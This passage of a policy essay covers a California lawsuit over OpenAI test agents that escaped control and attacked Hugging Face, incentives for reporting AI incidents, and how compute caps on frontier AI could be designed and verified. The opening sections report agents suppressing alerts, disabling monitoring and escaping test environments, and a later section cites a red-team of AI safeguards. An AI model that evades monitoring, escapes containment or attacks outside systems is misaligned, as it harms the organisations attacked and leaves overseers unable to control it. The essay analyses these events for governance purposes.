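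The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance by letting agents break into other organisations' systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations.

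Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This shows other developers that a candid report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

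OpenAI's complaint has some merit, because a developer that had hidden similar failures would be harder to sue. But Bonta is suing over how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about safety, and developers would have less reason to test safely if a state never sued over unsafe testing. He also argues that OpenAI has disclosed too little. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's claim that the company hasn't answered detailed questions about the attacks.

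California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The larger threat to OpenAI is the state's request that a judge order it to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and make changes to its business.

A developer that weighs only money will hide incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Suppose disclosing an incident costs it $50 million in legal fees and lost business, while staying silent and being found out costs $200 million. It will disclose when the chance of discovery is above 25%. It would report an attack on another company if the victim had a 90% chance of tracing it, since silence would cost $180 million on average. It would hide an escape that harmed nobody and had a 5% chance of being discovered, since silence would cost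 only $10 million on average.

Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the cost of being found out would barely change this. The developer would disclose when the chance of discovery was above 24.9%. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in annual turnover would be $1.2 billion, which would lower the tipping point to about 3.6%. The developer would then report the harmless escape if the rules covered it and the developer expected the full fine. A regulator could get the same result by making disclosure cheaper. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to $8 million, the tipping point would fall to 4% without any fine.

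### Immunity and confidentiality in aviation

In aviation, people can report safety problems at little risk to themselves. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976, collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but may not use a report to penalise the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

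Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has good reason to report it, even if nobody else noticed.

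This would be hard to copy for AI developers, partly because there are so few of them. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report that a swarm of agents had attacked a model-sharing platform would point to one of a handful of companies. California's anonymised annual report will have the same problem. If the state removes every detail that could identify a developer, it may also remove the details others need to prevent the next incident.

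Immunity would also be harder to grant. The FAA can promise not to impose its own penalties, but an AI developer could face action from dozens of state attorneys general, federal agencies and private plaintiffs. California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't stop Pennsylvania from suing. A federal law could, though a broad one would also protect companies that had been careless. A system modelled on aviation probably wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the aviation system gives no protection for accidents or crimes.

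Under an FAA programme for companies, an airline that reports its own violation before the agency learns of it, stops it at once and agrees to a lasting fix will usually avoid a fine. A similar rule for AI developers could cover near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment without harming anyone, and would suit them better than incidents that caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses near misses and systems that combine mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary channels.

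Individual engineers could also report, as pilots do. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or violations, but only those whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds test environments might see an escape first and have no protection under that part of the law. Wider protection would help, though a company might still guess which member of a five-person team had reported.

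### Sharing reports with rivals

Developers have more reason to share reports with each other. According to ITPro, misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the first company to notice the problem had warned the others, they might have avoided their incidents.

But each developer would still rather receive reports than send them. Suppose four developers each have one near miss a year. A developer loses 1, in effort and embarrassment, by writing up its near miss, and each of the other three gains 1 from reading the report. If everyone shares, each developer gains 3 and loses 1, for a total of 2. One that keeps quiet while the others share gets 3. The group could expel members that send nothing, which would lower their payoff to 0, but a member that sends nothing may have had no near misses that year. An evaluator working inside the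 company could tell whether it had, and Holland & Knight describe reporting incidents in real time as one of the jobs Amodei has in mind for embedded evaluators.

A small group of developers has an advantage in sharing incident reports. It is easier to see who contributes among four companies than among four hundred, and their engineers can discuss a failure in detail without publishing it. The hardest reports to share would be those that reveal how a developer trains its models or give attackers a method they could copy.

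### Who pays for the response

Even a prompt and detailed report achieves little if nobody is ready to act on it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond together when prevention fails. Everyone benefits from a good response, but the costs fall on the companies that have to slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Companies therefore invest too little and hope that others will do the work.

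Suppose a round-the-clock response centre would cost $30 million a year and save each of 20 companies $10 million. The total benefit would be $200 million, but no company would pay for the centre alone. Splitting the bill would cost each company $1.5 million, but each would be even better off if the other 19 paid. A government could solve this by charging all of them.

Hugging Face disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. A centre that could ask every developer to check its systems might have shortened that delay, although OpenAI's investigators might have needed the time anyway.

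Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to specific scenarios. For example, a cloud provider might promise to cut off a customer's agents within an hour of a confirmed attack, and a developer might promise to preserve its logs and pause similar tests. The plans would be checked for gaps and for reliance on help nobody had promised.

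Companies would have an incentive to file vague plans, because a precise promise limits what they can do later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as access to public compute or government contracts, and possibly requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. To collect the bond, the registry would have to know that those conditions had been met, and for a failure inside a developer, it would often have to learn this from the developer.

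## How would a compute limit work?

A compute limit would restrict what a developer can train, or how much research it can do on better models, whereas tests and incident reports deal with models that already exist.

Current laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act use compute as a threshold for extra duties, not as a limit. The EU's act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

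In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object that compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general one. They would rather regulate models by their use and training data. Their objection is stronger against a cap than against a threshold, because a cap would prevent a harmless model from being built, while a threshold would only give its developer some unnecessary work.

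The case for limiting compute is that regulators can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using a compute threshold to trigger a pause, which effectively makes the threshold a cap, and using evaluations to adjust it over time.

### Three things to cap

A government could cap the compute in a single training run, the number of chips a company has, or the share of those chips that it uses to make its models more capable. These limits would have very different effects. A company with a million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year.

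| Limit | What the company could still do in a year |
|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | About 12,600 training runs at the limit |
| No more than 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of work in total, including serving customers |
| No more than 15% of compute on capabilities research | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of capabilities research, even in a single run |

The run cap limits the largest model but permits a huge number of experiments. The share cap reduces the number of experiments but permits a training run 1,900 times larger than the run cap allows. The chip cap restricts everything, including services that nobody considers dangerous.

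### Capping training runs

The most detailed proposal for a cap on training-run compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

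Under the draft treaty, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Above that, the developer would have to report its code, data and expected FLOP to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

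A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which is any further training after a model's initial training run. The draft treats all new training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. Otherwise, a developer could take an existing model far above the cap and train it with almost another 10²⁴ FLOP.

Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. The table compares them with a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is small for a frontier developer.

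| Training compute | Significance | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training ban | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 3 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Passed first by GPT-4 | 50 years | 29 days |

The 16-chip rule would therefore protect the ban much better than it would protect the reporting duty. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could secretly pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, but would need five years to pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. That calculation assumes the owner can't secretly combine many small clusters, which inspectors would have to check.

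The cap is also far below the current frontier. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement reports about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Scher and colleagues describe as near-frontier, used four and five times the permitted compute, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at the same scale.

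Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They would also restrict research into such methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports their view that a cap isn't enough by itself. It found that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

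The draft resembles an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Miotti also set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but put the lower threshold at 10²¹. Between the two, developers would have to follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The main difference is that Miotti's treaty would prohibit countries from possessing or using any system above the limit, so on its wording they would have had to withdraw GPT-4. MIRI's version spares existing models. This would be much less demanding for the companies and their customers, but it would also leave in use any dangerous model that developers finish before the treaty takes effect.

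*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes that the US government ask companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's limit is higher because it would allow models well beyond GPT-4, while MIRI's is meant to stop developers before they can train an AI that automates AI research.

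The counting rules can matter as much as the limit itself. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²³. Each run is below a limit of 10²⁴, but *Keep the Future Human* would count both towards the smaller model, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴, because the smaller model benefits from the first run. MIRI's draft closes a different loophole. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so the draft counts the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

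### Capping chips

A cap on a company's chips would be simpler, since regulators wouldn't have to decide where one training run ended and another began. It would also limit research that involves no large run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* considers a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, which would let someone own and use five H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, well below MIRI's limit for a single run.

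A cap that low would put frontier developers out of business. A cap high enough to let them serve hundreds of millions of people would also give them plenty of compute for research, and they could move chips from serving customers to research whenever they wanted to catch up with a rival. A chip cap would also have to count rented chips, or a company could sell its data centres and lease them back. MIRI's draft avoids a general cap on ownership and would let a company keep a large stock of chips, as long as they were in a monitored facility and used for permitted work.

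### Capping the share used for research

Dean and Larsen's proposal limits how a company uses its compute, not how much it has in total. Their example shows how a developer might divide its compute before and after a cap of about 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
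| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes training better models, running experiments to improve algorithms, and preparing training data, as well as work by the company's internal AI agents on these tasks. A small part of the compute for serving customers also counts if the developer later trains on the results. In the first column, that part is 2% of all compute, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

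For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the change would take about 450,000 away from capabilities research. Roughly 320,000 of those would go to customers, and the rest would be split about evenly between misuse monitoring and other research. The cap wouldn't require that division, so a company could give all of the freed chips to customers or leave them idle.

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log each job, classify it using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so readers could see what each company had put there.

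Dean and Larsen want companies to start in January 2027. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would have incentives to move resources to uses such as serving customers and developing new applications only after it passed a threshold. Waiting avoids a needless slowdown, but it relies on measuring the danger in time, and METR and Anthropic already disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its own thresholds.

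### How much time a share cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems improve AI so fast that capabilities soar. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal.

A simpler calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, expects roughly another year of fourfold growth in compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company starts with 100 units of compute and its compute keeps growing at that rate, its research compute changes as follows.

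| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% on capabilities research | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 15% on capabilities research | 15 | 60 | 240 |

The capped company remains about a year behind where it would have been. This estimate assumes that progress depends only on current research compute, that the company would otherwise have kept devoting 64% to research, and that it complies from the first day. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the same cut would delay the company by about 19 months.

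The actual delay could be shorter because a company would cancel its least useful experiments first, and its researchers would still have ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a developer that gives up a large share loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. But if AI systems are already doing much of the research, cutting their compute also delays the better systems that would have done the next round.

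The table also shows that a constant share delays progress once but doesn't keep slowing it. After the initial cut, research compute grows as fast as it would have without the cap. To hold research compute at 15 units, the company would have to lower the share to under 4% after one year and under 1% after two. Slower growth in compute would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete.

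A fixed limit on research compute would avoid this problem. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research, with a progressive tax on research below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for those that grow more gradually. A separate cap on training runs would make evasion harder. This design would limit research without limiting the chips that serve customers. But it would treat a company with ten thousand researchers the same as one with a hundred, and it would still require defining research, which is difficult.

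Lifland and colleagues also suggest barring companies from using an AI model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finishes training. A company could still use all its chips for research, but not its best models. They describe this and the other limits they consider as imperfect proxies for risk, which is what pacing should reduce.

### What developers and customers would lose

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a rare look at how a frontier developer divides its spending. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. This split is close to that of Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, although Anthropic's 66% includes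 safety research.

Suppose capabilities research was 60% of the compute bill, or about $5.4 billion. Capping it at 15% would have freed about $4 billion of compute. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It could therefore probably have sold much of the freed capacity. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who brought in $16.3 billion. Even if the extra capacity had earned only $2 for each dollar of compute, it would have added $8 billion in revenue in six months.

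Chips are also scarce in the wider market. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. If every frontier developer moved chips to customers at the same time, prices would fall, which would help start-ups and reduce the developers' earnings. Customers would get cheaper and faster access to existing models but wait longer for better ones.

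A share cap could therefore raise a developer's income at first, but it would hurt the developer later if a rival without a cap released a better model. So a company might readily accept a cap that applied to everyone and still refuse to adopt one alone.

MIRI's cap would cost developers much more. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the compute is delivered, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the latest pace. Those contracts make sense if better models keep attracting customers. Under MIRI's agreement, Anthropic would have to pay for them by selling models it already had, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, sacrifice some useful AI and give up the US lead. They think this is justified because they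 consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

A cap on American companies alone would also affect their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk puts that lead at about seven months, based on released models, but argues that it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American progress. They train on the answers of American models and adopt methods that US companies have already tested, so they would have less to copy if the US slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on inputs such as compute would cause the US to lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it. That margin looks thin for a delay of a year, which would reduce even a lead of 13 or 14 months to one or two.

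### What would happen to safety research

Under Dean and Larsen's cap, a safety project that also made models more capable would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%. This would discourage companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, but it could hurt some of the most useful safety research. For example, a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A company short of research compute might drop work on that method in favour of a project with a larger commercial benefit.

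Projects without that side effect would be exempt from the cap, but the company wouldn't have to fund them, so the increase from 4% to 11% in the example is the company's choice. Lifland and colleagues propose compulsory shares, which would guarantee about 25% for safety but risk supporting research that nobody would otherwise consider worthwhile.

MIRI's run cap would let researchers study existing models but not build better ones to study. Even making an old model safer would be illegal if it needed more than 10²³ FLOP, unless the coalition made an exception. The draft allows exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

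Whether a compute cap would harm safety depends on how researchers are likely to solve alignment. Some companies hope to have advanced AI do most of the work, and a cap would deprive them of the systems they planned to use. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be neither aligned nor able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be too dangerous to build for this purpose. Miotti takes an intermediate position, in which an international agency would research highly powerful systems to learn how to control them. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that a multinational consortium provide democratic oversight of advanced AI and that companies be required to present evidence of safety before carrying out critical experiments.

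### When a cap should end

If a cap ended too early, much of what its members gave up would be wasted, but a cap with no clear end might attract few members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties for guidance and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

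Finke grades several conditions for raising a compute limit by how well each one tracks the real danger (accuracy) and how easily everyone can agree that it has been met (verifiability).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it does |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Safety below the cap may not continue above it |
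| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | They may never agree to create one |
| Safety and society's preparations improve | High | Medium | Nobody has defined how much is enough |

The most accurate condition is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a trial in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its limit because of a safeguard that failed within days of public testing.

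Finke would impose the cap now and settle the conditions later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, along with controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Miotti's treaty would lift the ban when its agency had compelling evidence that it could build the banned systems safely.

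These designs favour different sides in a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the cap ends unless the members agree to continue it, so a country that wants to race can end it by refusing. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China can each veto a higher limit, so either could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. Either could also veto a lower limit when better methods made one necessary. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the two countries' approval.

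The designs also differ on how quickly a country could leave the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, the members would have time to respond. MIRI would require 12 months, during which the other members could make sure that the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A member that left would probably be a greater danger than a country outside the treaty, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China.

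Even a cap that ends at the right time could end too abruptly. A company that raised research's share of its compute from 15% back to 64% overnight would quadruple its research compute. Raising the share over two years would instead add about 6% a month to the growth from new chips. Finke also envisages raising a run cap in steps.

A sudden catch-up after a pause does not always increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses at one level of capability while its compute keeps growing. The pause prolongs the danger from the AI model it already has. When the developer resumes, its additional compute takes it through the later levels faster, so it spends less time exposed to the dangers of each. In the paper's example, these effects cancel out if the pause begins at month 12.8. An earlier pause reduces the total risk even if researchers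 learn nothing from it, and a later one increases the risk unless they learn enough to compensate.

That result assumes that moving twice as fast doubles the danger but halves the time it lasts. If researchers who hurry also miss warning signs, the danger could grow faster than the speed, and even an early pause could make matters worse once developers rush to catch up. Ending the cap gradually would reduce that danger, but developers would have to keep obeying a limit that everyone knew was about to disappear.

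## Can compliance with a compute limit be verified?

A developer that claims to have kept to a compute limit is claiming that it has a certain number of chips, that they are where it says they are, that they ran certain jobs, and that those jobs were within the limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. But most of the evidence today comes from the companies themselves, and stronger checks would need inspectors, new hardware or legal powers.

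| Step | Evidence available today | What a stronger check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Chipmakers' revenue and company filings | A legal duty to report chips |
| Locate them | Power use, supply chain records, intelligence | Inspectors on site, or chips that report their location |
| Establish what they ran | The company's own logs | Inspectors in data centres, or hardware that records the work |
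| Classify the work | The company's own categories | Access to code, data and staff |
| Audit the result | Reviews by assessors the company has invited | A right of access, and penalties for false reports |

### Counting and locating chips

Analysts estimate the world's stock of AI chips mainly from financial data. Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of it, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. These estimates give a rough total but don't show which building a chip is in.

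Company filings have a similar weakness. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's stock market filing reports $8.95 billion of spending on compute and names four kinds of chip, but doesn't break the total down among them. A regulator couldn't convert that total into H100-equivalents without knowing what Anthropic paid for each kind. With a 20% discount, Anthropic could buy 25% more chips for the same money.

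Governments could count chips more accurately at the factories. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the coalition to track each new chip, which is practical because few companies make them. Existing chips would be harder to find, so intelligence and law enforcement agencies would combine supply chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspected sites. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse to make them and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

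Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking down even as the stock grows, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. At 3.3-fold growth a year, today's chips will be only about 9% of the total in two years. But an inventory that covered 99% of a million H100-equivalents would miss 10,000, and those could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in three days.

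*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm that declared chips stay where they should. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, starting immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a mechanism on the chip could prove its location remotely, which would reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues consider such mechanisms too immature to replace physical access. They also think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet but may be built later, so a delay would make the inventory harder to complete.

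### What the chips ran

A company's chip count shows its capacity but not how it used that capacity. The simplest way to find out is to put inspectors inside the company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving them access to digital records and having them work alongside employees in labs and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. It argues that hiding an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult. Anthropic already gives METR's researchers broad access to its staff and internal material, although their job is to assess the company's risks rather than account for every chip.

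Rival governments would be more reluctant to let each other's inspectors read code. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would start with a simpler check of whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access to do this. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish more kinds of work, allowing more safe uses with fewer inspections.

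Researchers have proposed hardware that would reveal less to the inspecting side. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps on a data centre's network connections and a separate environment that checks the work by repeating computations. The inspecting country would receive only a disclosure in an agreed format, and neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a dedicated processor in a secure enclosure to AI hardware. The processor could, among other uses, count the FLOP in a job that ran on many chips, which is the quantity a cap on training runs limits.

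*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years, without a scientific breakthrough, if they made a serious effort that included building and installing specialised hardware. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification. The timeline is an engineering forecast that will remain untested until someone has built such a data centre and experts have tried to defeat its safeguards.

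A cap on training runs also requires inspectors to recognise when separate jobs are parts of one run. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that it is probably possible to detect developers splitting or modifying their work to avoid regulation. Their method relies on what cloud providers can observe. A developer that owned its data centres would have no outside provider to do the checking, so an inspector would need access similar to a cloud provider's.

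### From logs to a public disclosure

A cap on the share of compute used for research poses a different problem, because an auditor has to know what each job was for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into confirming that the compute auditors can see was used as the company claims, and confirming that the company isn't using any compute they can't see. For example, a company with a million chips might declare only 800,000 and truthfully report that 15% of those did capabilities research. If the 200,000 undeclared chips did only capabilities research, the real share would be 32%.

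Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs both checks, even if the plan doesn't limit compute. For example, a rule that requires companies to monitor their AI agents achieves little if the companies can run unmonitored agents on hidden chips.

Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would be based on a job log. Each entry would record who started the job, what kind of chip it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would include the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model, how much text it processed and whether the company later trained on the results. The log would also link jobs to the AI agents that launched them, so an auditor could follow a chain of automated research.

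The log would have gaps because some customers have an agreement that the developer won't keep their data. Auditors would have no transcripts of these customers' work and would have to classify it from other information. The company would also have to convert its chip hours into H100-equivalents, and a conversion rate that favoured one kind of chip would change the reported shares. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use.

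For each disclosure, the company would choose about 30 non-capabilities projects at random, with probability proportional to the compute they used. If 5% of the compute reported as non-capabilities work belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including at least one misclassified project. At 1%, the chance would be 26%, but the company would draw a new sample every two weeks, so a misclassified project would almost certainly appear within a year.

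A reader still has to recognise the misclassified project, which may be difficult from the company's own description. An auditor who can read the code and talk to the researchers has a much better chance. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by temporarily requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The auditor would then only have to detect research, without deciding what kind it was.

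A third-party auditor would check the disclosure, which would include the methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. Audits can vary widely in thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Stating the level in the disclosure would let readers judge how much to trust the percentages.

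### How much a 6% error matters

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had to slow down would be under strong pressure to get around the rules. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The 6% figure is a forecast for a proposed system, not an error rate from real audits, and it assumes that companies accept the additional measures.

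Suppose the error is 6% of the company's total compute, all in the company's favour. A company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research would really be using 21%. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would shorten the delay from almost 13 months to almost 10, so the cap would still have most of its effect.

The same error would be too large for a cap on training runs. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could exceed the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit within 12 hours. An auditor can therefore check a share cap with an approximate answer, but needs to account for nearly every chip to rule out a single forbidden run.

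Dean and Larsen warn that even with better logs, executives could lie or employees could break the rules without their leaders' knowledge. A company could also satisfy the measurement while defeating its purpose, without lying outright. They worry most that a company could classify capabilities research as something else or use compute outside its own systems, and they want companies to make explicit statements about both. If false statements carried legal liability, the chief executive and board would have their own reason to check the figures.

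### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even if inspectors counted every FLOP correctly, the cap would become less strict as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in two years' time would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. In general, after t years of e-fold gains, a cap of C permits what now takes

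C × eᵗ.

The table also includes two faster rates, which are hypothetical. Gains might speed up if AI systems did more of the research, for example.

| Annual efficiency gain | What a 10²⁴ cap permits after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until it permits what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 years |

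At the slowest of these rates, the cap would permit the equivalent of more than twice DeepSeek-R1's training compute after two years. At the fastest, it would permit the equivalent of a model well above California's threshold for frontier models.

The coalition could lower the cap to compensate. With threefold gains a year, it would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. With sixteenfold gains, the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the threshold for monitoring training in the MIRI draft. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. With threefold gains, 16 H100s would be as useful after two years as 144 are now, so the equivalent limit would be fewer than two chips. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

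Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which the average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Steady gains would give a coalition time to lower its limits, but another jump like that might come with little warning.

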